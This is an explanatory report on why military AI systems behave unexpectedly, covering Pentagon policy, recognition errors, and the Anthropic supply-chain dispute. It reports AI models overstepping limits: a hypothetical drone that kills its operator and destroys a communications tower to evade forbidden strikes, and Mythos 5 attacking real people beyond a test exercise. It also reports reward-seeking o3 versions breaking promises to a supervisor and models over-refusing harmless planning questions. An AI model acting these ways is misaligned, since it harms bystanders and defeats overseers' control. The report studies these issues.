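# Unexpected behaviour in military AI systems: design, malfunction, interaction and cyber manipulation

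## What counts as unexpected behaviour

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones and missiles, identify objects in video and suggest plans to commanders. Such a system behaves unexpectedly when it does something that its designers, its operators, the commander who deployed it or the opponent did not foresee. This includes breakdowns, but a weapon can also surprise its own crew while working exactly as its makers specified.

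Suppose an armed drone crosses the front line, flies on for ten minutes, then turns round and heads for the unit that launched it, with its warhead still live. The drone may have lost its radio link, and its designers may have written a rule that sends it home whenever that happens, without adding that it should make the warhead safe on the way. Its recognition software may have labelled the unit's own trucks as hostile because the enemy drives the same model. The drone may be working properly by itself, but another friendly drone has reserved the airspace ahead, and the software that keeps the two apart has sent this one back over its own lines. Or an enemy may be transmitting false satellite-navigation signals, known as spoofing, so that the drone's computer places the enemy's trench where the friendly one is.

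Unexpected behaviour looks the same from the ground whether it comes from design, malfunction, interaction or cyber manipulation, but each cause needs a different remedy. Engineers can rewrite a rule, collect new training images, change how drones share airspace or protect a receiver from spoofing, and each repair fixes only one of the four problems. Spoofing is also the only one that involves an attacker to retaliate against.

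### From sensor to action

A drone's behaviour results from a chain of steps. A sensor turns the surroundings into numbers, and classification software turns the numbers into a label, usually with a score, such as "tank, 0.93". A decision step then selects an action by combining the label with orders and limits, such as a map of where the drone may attack and a minimum score for attacking. A motor, fuze or launcher carries out the action. Errors pass from one step to the next because each step works from the previous step's output and often has no other information about the surroundings. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, a faultless decision rule will send the drone to attack the tractor.

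Any of these steps may involve AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, the Pentagon's definition of AI covers any machine ability to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or learning from experience. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. Maven, a flagship project that dates from 2017, is used for classification. It detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity.

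How engineers build a step affects who can foresee its results. With hand-written rules ("if the radio is silent for thirty seconds, fly home"), anyone with access to the code can read what the system will do. Surprises come from situations the engineers forgot, or from rules that make sense individually but conflict with each other.

A neural network is a large set of numerical weights, with no such readable rule. Engineers train it by showing it labelled images while a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's labels come close to the correct ones. The result usually works well on images that resemble the training set. But whatever the network uses to distinguish a tank from a tractor is spread across millions of weights, and even the designers can't confidently predict what it will do with an image unlike those it was trained on.

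Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of labelled examples. The system tries out actions, typically in a simulator, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earned points. Because the designer specifies only the score, the system may learn behaviour that the designer never imagined.

Language-model agents are the newest of these techniques. Each is built around a network trained to continue text. Surrounding software gives the model a goal in ordinary words and a set of tools, which might include a map database and a channel for tasking drones. The model writes the next step, the software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats. An agent can act differently on two runs of the same instruction, or on two instructions that a human reader would consider equivalent. The Pentagon uses of AI that GAO examined included agentic AI.

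### How much the operator decides

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department replaced it on 25 January 2023. The current glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Operator-supervised systems are a sub-class designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is for use only against individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

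Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", which roughly matches the semi-autonomous class, or "on the loop", which is closest to the supervised class. This comparison appears in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its users *intend* it to do, so a single machine may seem to meet both definitions. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril are an example. According to Just Security, they can complete a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drones could therefore qualify as autonomous weapons,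 but they are reportedly operated as semi-autonomous ones as a matter of procedure.

Outsiders can't see the procedures a crew follows when operating a weapon. An enemy who recovers the wreck of a drone learns what it could do but very little about how its crew operated it. A 2021 report to the United Nations Security Council described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and maintains that a human operator performs the strikes.

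Even on one's own side, the boundary can become unclear during a mission. The department allows an operator to select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a group, but not a general class such as every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A programmer could reasonably assume that they may and a commander that they may not, in which case the drones' behaviour would surprise the commander.

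Language-model agents fit the scheme badly. The Department of Defense excludes non-weapon systems, unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities from the Directive. An agent that sifts intelligence and proposes courses of action to a staff officer is not a weapon, but it may influence the choice of target more than the missile's software does. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents belong.

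### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The glossary lists possible causes including human error, coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, spoofing, decoys, supply-chain tampering and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". All four explanations of the returning drone could therefore count as failures. This definition suits a safety engineer, who wants to reduce every kind of failure, but is less useful to an officer who has to work out which kind has just occurred.

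Because the definition of failure includes *perceived* loss of function, it also covers cases where a crew wrongly concludes that its drone has gone astray. For the department, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require zero risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging anything.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not ..." to attack. It includes excessive collateral damage, so a missile that hits the right tank but also kills a crowd beside it can qualify. The 2012 version of the policy, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it was new, had "human operators" instead of "commanders or operators". If an operator deliberately strikes a truck that the commander meant to spare, the present wording arguably covers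 the strike, whereas the old wording would hardly do so.

If a navigation fault makes the returning drone fly over its own side's trench and land harmlessly, the event meets the definition of a failure but not of an unintended engagement, because nobody used force.

These definitions may be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order meant to speed up the adoption of AI, gave the Pentagon (which the memorandum calls the Department of War) 90 days to update the Directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite, treating the 2023 text as the policy then in force. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline fell on 3 September. News coverage since then gives no sign of a new text, but this does not confirm that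 none exists. The January 2023 wording is best read as the latest public version, and as provisional.

### Harm without malfunction

A malfunction is a departure from what a system's makers specified. The term is narrower than the department's "failure" and excludes much harmful behaviour.

For example, the Department of Defense's Directive classes homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Nothing in the missile guarantees this. If a freighter sails into the search area while the missile is in the air, the seeker may home in on the freighter even though every component is working.

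Recognition software can also meet its specification and still lead a drone to attack civilians. Suppose a classifier must recognise at least 90 per cent of tanks and mistake no more than 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and it meets both figures exactly. A drone carrying it watches a road on which 1,000 vehicles pass, 50 of them tanks. The classifier correctly labels 45 of the tanks, but it also labels 19 of the 950 civilian vehicles as tanks. If the drone attacks every vehicle labelled as a tank, 19 of its 64 attacks, or about 30 per cent, hit civilian vehicles.

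A specification with this result is itself defective, and the distinction does not excuse the people who wrote it. A technician who takes the drone apart will find no fault, and replacing it with another of the same model will change nothing. Somebody has to change the requirement or keep the drone away from roads where civilian traffic outnumbers tanks nineteen to one.

Malfunction is harder to identify in trained networks. Nobody writes down the correct label for every image a network may process, so the specification is often just an error rate, like the 2 per cent above, which a single wrong label can't breach. After one bad strike, it may be impossible to say whether the network malfunctioned until someone has gathered enough further cases to tell whether its error rate has risen.

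### Reliability and predictability

The White House's June 2026 memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. It also has entries for steerability and controllability, but none for predictability, which is how well a given person can foresee what a system will do in a given situation.

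A landmine shows why the omission matters. If it explodes under 99 of every 100 people who step on it, its mechanism is reliable and even predictable. Yet the soldier who buries it can't say whom it will kill, or whether that will be during the war or after it, because what will set it off is unknown. An autonomous weapon that searches an area for anything matching a description creates some of the same uncertainty, since the operator who activates it doesn't know which objects will match. The Department of Defense's Directive excludes mines. It narrows this uncertainty for the weapons it covers by requiring that they complete engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input.

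Two systems can also be equally reliable but very different in how predictable they are. For example, two drones might each strike the right target on 95 sorties out of 100. The first drone's five errors all happen over water, where glare interferes with its camera, while the second drone's errors follow no pattern that its crew can find. A commander can avoid nearly all of the first drone's errors by keeping it away from water, but must either accept the second drone's error rate of one in twenty or ground it.

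Predictability depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the second drone's logs might discover that it errs whenever two radio messages arrive at the same instant. The engineer could then predict its behaviour, but the crew would still find it baffling. The department requires that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments" but does not specify whose expectations they must meet.

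### Unexpected to whom

Designers, operators, commanders and opponents know different things about a weapon. A designer knows the specification and the training data but seldom knows the battlefield. An operator knows the controls and the immediate situation. A commander may know only what the weapon is supposed to achieve, and an opponent sees only what it does. The entries below describe typical cases, and particular cases will differ.

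| Source of surprise | Designer | Operator | Commander | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design choice | Seldom: the behaviour follows from the specification | Often. *Example: a missile homes in on a freighter that has entered its search area* | Often | Often |
| Recognition error | Surprised by the instance, less by the kind. *Example: a network that has seen only summer images labels a snow-covered tractor a tank* | Usually | Usually | Usually |
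| Interaction between systems | Usually: each team knows its own system best | Usually | Usually | Usually, and may take it for a plan |
| Manipulation | Mainly where the method is new | Usually | Usually | No. *Example: a unit feeds a drone false positions and waits where it will come down* |

Behaviour that surprises an opponent needs to be treated separately, because armed forces want to surprise the enemy and such behaviour is not in itself a fault. It becomes dangerous when the opponent believes that an accident was ordered. This section does not count haste as a separate source of unexpected behaviour, because lowering safety standards to field weapons sooner makes the other sources more likely.

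The rows overlap. People chose the summer images and set the score at which the drone attacks, so most recognition errors result partly from design choices. Manipulation often exploits a weakness that could also have caused an accident. Paint that makes a network classify a truck as a tank exploits the same flaw as snow on a tractor, but someone applied the paint deliberately.

Interactions are the hardest to classify, because each part may be behaving as specified. Normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of disasters in complex, closely linked systems, starts from this point. The Department of Defense requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" before fielding. Emergent behaviour is what a group of parts does together that no part does alone. Since testers can't specify behaviour they haven't anticipated, the requirement presumably means running the parts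 together under many conditions and observing the results.

An adversary can also exploit an accident it did not cause, turning it into something like manipulation after the fact. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) made public six questions to Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed adversaries' efforts to "deliberately cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents" in order to undermine American basing and overflight rights. An adversary needs access to the weapon, its sensors or its surroundings to cause an incident, but if a drone goes wrong by itself over an ally's territory, the adversary only has to influence what the ally believes about it.

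## Behaviour that follows from the design

A weapon can surprise people while doing what its makers built or trained it to do. The makers may want its behaviour to be hard to predict, or they may have trained it towards an objective that differs from what they intended. Its supplier may have added a limit or a function that the crew does not know about.

### Deliberate randomness

Suppose an army sends a drone past an enemy air-defence team every day. There are two routes, and the team can guard only one of them at a time. The drone's chance of getting through depends on both sides' choices:

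| | Enemy guards north | Enemy guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes north | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Drone goes south | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the drone takes the same route every day, the enemy will notice and guard it. The drone then gets through one time in five on the northern route and one time in two on the southern route, so the southern route is the best fixed choice.

Suppose the drone's software instead picks the route at random, going north with probability *p*. If the enemy guards the north, the drone's chance of getting through is 0.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.8*p*. If the enemy guards the south, it is 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.4*p*. A well-informed enemy will guard whichever route makes the drone's chance lower. Raising *p* lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the drone does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 5/12. Its chance of getting through is then 2/3, whichever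 route the enemy guards.

Game theorists call such a rule a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side has a best mixed strategy in any two-player game of pure conflict with a finite number of options. The enemy's best mixed strategy here is to guard the north one day in three, which limits the drone to the same 2/3.

The random rule guarantees the drone a 2/3 chance of getting through, but randomness helps mainly against an enemy who watches and adapts. Against an enemy who guards the south every day out of habit, a drone that always went north would get through nine times in ten, while the random rule would still succeed only two times in three.

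It also depends on keeping each draw secret. If the enemy can work out the day's route in advance, perhaps by studying the random-number generator in a captured drone, the drone faces a guarded route every time. Its chance falls to 5/12 × 0.2 + 7/12 × 0.5 = 0.375, which is lower than if it flew south every day and the enemy knew.

The rule also makes planning harder for the drone's own side. With a fixed route, a commander clears one corridor and warns one friendly battery not to shoot. If the drone draws its route after take-off, the commander must clear both corridors and warn both batteries. If the northern route crosses a village, the commander must accept before every sortie that the drone may fly over it.

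A commander can avoid much of this by having staff make the random choice before launch and tell the units concerned. The enemy remains just as uncertain, though it could intercept any message about the route. This doesn't work for choices that depend on what happens in flight, such as which way to turn when an interceptor approaches. The commander can know the odds of each turn in advance, but not which one the weapon will make. The Pentagon's requirement that weapons "function as anticipated" leaves open whether knowing the odds is enough.

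Randomness also makes faults harder to find. Suppose a software error makes the drone go north half the time instead of five times in twelve. An enemy who noticed could guard the north and cut the drone's chance from 0.67 to 0.6, but no single flight would look wrong. Analysts using flight records alone would need about 280 sorties for a four-in-five chance of detecting the error, if they accepted a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the drone records the random number behind each draw, an engineer can replay a flight and check it in minutes.

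Opposing observers have no such record. A drone that follows the rule correctly has about a 7 per cent chance of going north on three given days in a row. An enemy officer who sees this may reasonably report that the other side has changed its plan, even though no one has changed it.

### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

In specification gaming, a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that the objective's author did not want. Even a system that does only simple arithmetic can do this.

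Suppose a drone's camera picks out an object that has a 60 per cent chance of being an enemy missile launcher. The drone can fire at once. Or it can circle for another minute, which will settle what the object is but will give a real launcher a 20 per cent chance of escaping. The designers train the drone in a simulator, awarding one point for each launcher hit and deducting nothing for hitting anything else. Over 100 such encounters, the two policies compare as follows:

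| | Launchers hit | Other objects hit | Score with no cost for errors | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Confirm first | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Under the original score, the drone therefore learns to fire before confirming. Firing at once would score higher even if the object had a 5 per cent chance of being a launcher instead of 60 per cent, because waiting always loses a fifth of the real launchers and never adds to the score.

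A penalty of more than 0.3 points per error makes confirming the better policy for these objects. Even with a one-point penalty, the drone still does best to fire immediately at any object that has more than a five-in-six chance of being a launcher. Just above that threshold, nearly one shot in six hits something else. The size of the penalty therefore in effect sets how many wrong strikes are acceptable, even if the engineer who chose it only wanted training to run smoothly.

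Designers must also decide who counts the errors. Suppose the deduction is one point per error, but reviewers examine only a quarter of the strikes and deduct nothing for errors in the rest. The average deduction per error drops to 0.25 points, so firing at once scores 50, while confirming first still scores 48. The designers penalised errors because they wanted few of them, but the score includes only the errors that reviewers find.

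If a real drone has only one missile, firing early means losing the chance to hit a later target, which acts as a hidden penalty. Engineers can also add a hand-written rule that blocks the launcher until a second sensor confirms the target. This rule works whatever behaviour the drone learned in training, provided the confirmation is sound.

The best-known military story about a badly stated objective is about an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary of his talk described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator forbade some of the strikes, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

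The story spread quickly online as an account of a real simulation. Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that the Air Force denied having run any such test. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Hamilton also said he had misspoken.

The reasoning in a thought experiment can still be checked with a simple example. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth one point each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that stops the operator from sending orders and attacks every site scores 10. Deducting five points for killing the operator lowers the score for that option to 5, but the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower that transmits the orders.

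Attacking the operator or the tower helps the drone only if it may fire unless someone forbids it. If each shot needs the operator's approval, a drone that cuts itself off scores nothing, so it does best to leave the operator alone. The simulator would also have to include an operator and a tower that the drone could hit, because reinforcement learning depends on actions the system has tried. The story therefore describes a real weakness in one kind of design, but it is not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

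### Evidence from language models

Researchers have better evidence about language models, many of which are also trained by score. An automated grader marks each answer or completed task. A model might learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. These goals are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

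In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a grader's wishes from that of the developers' wishes by making the two appear to disagree. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Since the copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leaders, a large gap in their behaviour would show that the grader's supposed wishes were steering them.

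The documents had to describe both authorities because, in early trials where they described only one, models tended to infer that the others had the same preferences as that one. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its users.

The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24 per cent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In 14 coding tests where the authorities disagreed about trivial matters such as quotation mark style, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, though unevenly.

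These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the product that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it had seen any of the documents. It usually broke the promise, and the documents saying that the grader valued honesty changed that.

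In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict the model's cyber abilities were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into software that an uninvolved person maintained. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

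The institute's researchers then replayed the episode in a simulation without internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's written reasoning often described its targets as simulated characters, on grounds that did not support this. When the researchers added evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was outside the exercise. But it attacked as often as before. It still attacked in three of 25 replays after the researchers added an explicit note not to. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm.

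The cause is less certain than the behaviour. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce a model that pursues a task past the limits its users intended, which would make the incident similar to the case of the drone that fires early. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They add that settling this would require detailed information about the training process.

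How much of this applies to a weapon depends on how engineers built its software. The findings about pleasing graders don't transfer to a missile seeker that learned from labelled images, because it has no model of a grader and can do little except steer. A drone controller trained by reinforcement learning can learn unintended behaviour that earns a high score, whether or not it has anything like a belief about who awards the score. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2025 report, makes this argument and lists "reward hacking", another name for specification gaming, among the dangers.

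The same report warns of goal misgeneralisation, in which the score is right but the system learns a goal that matches it only in training. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. The score was already correct, so the designers needed to move the coin during training.

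The military systems most like those in the language-model experiments are agents that draft plans or assign tasks to drones. A staff officer might get a correct answer from such an agent about whether a strike would be lawful, but the July incident suggests that this answer is weak evidence of what the agent will do several hours into a difficult task.

The percentages do not carry over to military systems, since they depend on the model, the task and the safeguards. There also seems to be no public record of a fielded weapon gaming its score. An agent can act only through the tools its software provides, so a badly trained agent with no tool for releasing a weapon can give bad advice but cannot fire. Similarly, the institute's researchers want to secure their own tests so that a model could do no harm even if it tried.

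### Limits and functions from the supplier

A supplier can also stop a weapon from working after selling it. It may keep the ability to send an "off" command, issue a licence that expires unless renewed, or run the software on its own servers, where it can close the customer's account. If a drone's licence expires, a crew that doesn't know about the licence will see only that the drone won't start. Every drone of that type may stop working on the same day, a common-mode failure in which many units fail at once from one shared cause.

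A seller has reason to want such control, because an enemy may capture the weapon or the buyer may later turn it on the seller's allies. But the buyer then depends on the seller's goodwill in wartime, and an enemy who steals the "off" command can use it too. In March 2025, when European buyers of the American F-35 fighter worried about a "kill switch", the Pentagon's programme office denied that one existed. The buyers still depended on American spare parts and software updates, and losing these could ground the aircraft, though more slowly than a kill switch would.

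A hidden function or limit is one the buyer does not know about. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly modified the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. If a Ukrainian crew had obtained such a missile elsewhere, the launcher's failure to fire it would have looked like a fault to them, but American officials would have expected it. An enemy can also plant hidden functions, but that is a form of cyber-attack.

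Limits that armed forces set for themselves are less likely to surprise a crew, because the crew learns about them in training. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American strike drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing the data link. According to Just Security, human operators still largely piloted them, giving up control only at the final dive.

AI models add a limit that is harder to locate. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by showing it examples, which produces a general tendency rather than a list of forbidden tasks. Nobody can tell a commander exactly which requests the model will refuse. If a planner asks for the blast radius of a bomb near a hospital in order to keep the hospital outside it, the model may refuse because the request resembles a plan to attack the hospital, and may then answer when the planner rewords it. The same training might stop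 someone with stolen access from planning a massacre.

A restriction in a contract, by contrast, limits what the customer may do without altering the software. If the customer ignores it, the model may still work perfectly well, but the supplier has grounds to sue or end the service.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The most prominent argument over supplier limits began with Anthropic's contract terms. The Department of Defense started using the company's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Both quotations are from the appeals court's later opinion,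 summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department on 9 January 2026 to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

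The government responded by ending a contract with Anthropic and restricting the company's other business. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on 27 February and 3 March. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

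The Pentagon argues that it needs to know a tool will be available for any lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, describes the problem as "operational uncertainty", since the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of something it depends on. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, so on its account the dispute was about who decides how the military may use Claude.

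Anthropic defends its usage limits and contests its punishment. A developer may know better than its customers where a model is unreliable, and can act on that knowledge by banning certain uses. In court, though, the company has argued mainly about the government's powers. In its latest petition, it objects that the government can now blacklist any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to reply that Congress required. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out these arguments.

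Two courts have reached opposite results. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the government had issued two designations under different statutes, which the company had to challenge separately. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She described the government's written record as "slim" and the designation as "unlawful retaliation" (the latter quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*) but blocks the wider campaign against the company.

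In Washington, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk under the other statute. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Writing on 20 November, Morse expected the court to grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Washington designation stands and the measures that Lin struck down remain blocked.

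At the hearing in the Washington case, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work." Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large language model, including those whose makers accept any lawful use, so they can't by themselves justify excluding one company. They would also support keeping such models out of autonomous weapons, which was one of Anthropic's two conditions. The Pentagon has a stronger argument about trust, because a supplier that objects to a mission might change or withdraw its model. The strength of that argument depends on how much access the supplier has once the model is running on military systems.

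### Whether to call it malfunction

If a malfunction is a departure from what the makers specified, a drone has not malfunctioned when it turns north because its program picked a direction at random, or when it fires early because doing so raised its score. The second case is open to a serious objection, because the score only approximates what the designers wanted, and can do so poorly. If the real specification is the designers' intention, a drone that fires at unconfirmed objects has departed from it and so has malfunctioned.

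Intentions are an unreliable standard because people can revise them after the event. A manufacturer could call every embarrassing strike a malfunction and every welcome one good design. A written specification, however inadequate, exists before the accident. Investigators who use it would also examine the score instead of the individual drone. The Pentagon's broader term "failure" covers the early shot whether the standard is the intention or the specification.

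Random behaviour and refusals are harder to classify as design or malfunction. If a drone's makers specified that it should go north five times in twelve and it goes north half the time, it is malfunctioning, even though no single turn breaks a rule that permits both directions. With a refusal, the supplier and the buyer may hold different specifications. A model that declines a task the contract rules out is working as both sides agreed. If it declines the planner's question about keeping a hospital safe, it is probably doing something neither side wanted.

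Legislation may eventually require officials to record such cases without first settling the argument. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would create a repository for data on what Liang calls "system failures, unintended behavior, and near-miss events". Liang described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain. Because the list separates unintended behaviour from failure, the repository could include a drone that did what its score rewarded. An investigator could classify that case correctly only if the entry included the score, any logged random draws and the limits that the supplier had set.

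## Recognition errors outside the conditions of training

Recognition software can fail even when its objective was sensible and it passed every test, because images from the battlefield differ from those used to train it. This difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

### How training produces the error

Suppose engineers want software that tells tanks from trucks. They photograph the tanks on a muddy training ground and the trucks on a paved road. A real network combines thousands of features, but a simplified one can use two, whether a turret is visible and how much mud is in the picture. Training adjusts the weight of each feature to separate the two sets of photographs. Mud fills most of each tank picture while the turret covers a few pixels, so suppose mud ends up with a weight of 4 and the turret with a weight of 2. The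 classifier adds up the weighted features, subtracts 3, and converts the total *s* into a probability that the object is a tank, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

| Object | Turret | Mud | Total | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on the muddy training ground | 1 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Truck on a road | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Tank on a road | 1 | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Truck in mud | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
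| Truck in twice as much mud | 0 | 2 | 5 | 99% |

A classifier trained only on photographs of tanks in mud and trucks on roads can label all of them correctly by relying on the background. If the engineers hold back a tenth of the photographs as a test, it will label those correctly too, because they follow the same pattern. It can then mistake a truck in mud for a tank.

The engineers can fix this by adding photographs of trucks in mud and tanks on roads, so that the system can't use mud to tell them apart. But they have to guess which coincidences matter, and a large image set contains many. For example, all the tank pictures may come from one camera or have been taken at the same time of day.

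Snow hides the edges of a vehicle. A camera pointed straight down misses the side view of the gun and tracks that a ground-level camera records. The enemy may also field something new. In 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine began welding sheds of sheet metal over their tanks, producing a shape that no pre-war image set contained. Forces also use decoys and camouflage to cause similar errors deliberately.

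Training on varied data may not be enough to prevent recognition errors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon that learns from many kinds of terrain but whose makers check it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in those checks, they may make it worse in the tropics, where they don't check it. The paper bases this argument on how such models generally behave and gives no accuracy figures for any weapon.

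### Why the stated confidence stays high

In the toy example, the model gives the truck in deep mud a higher probability of being a tank than any real tank in the training set. The formula measures how strongly the evidence favours one label over the other, not whether the picture resembles anything in the training set, so an extreme value of a misleading feature produces an extreme probability.

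Larger networks have the same weakness. A typical classifier divides 100 per cent confidence among its labels. If those are "tank", "truck" and "car", it has no other label for a combine harvester and may give "tank" nearly 100 per cent. In 2019 the computer scientist Matthias Hein and two colleagues proved that, for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

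A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that about 90 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.90 are right. Engineers can usually calibrate a model by adjusting its scores using images held out from training. The adjustment holds for similar images, but in new conditions a rule such as "attack only above 0.90" may let through the errors it is meant to stop.

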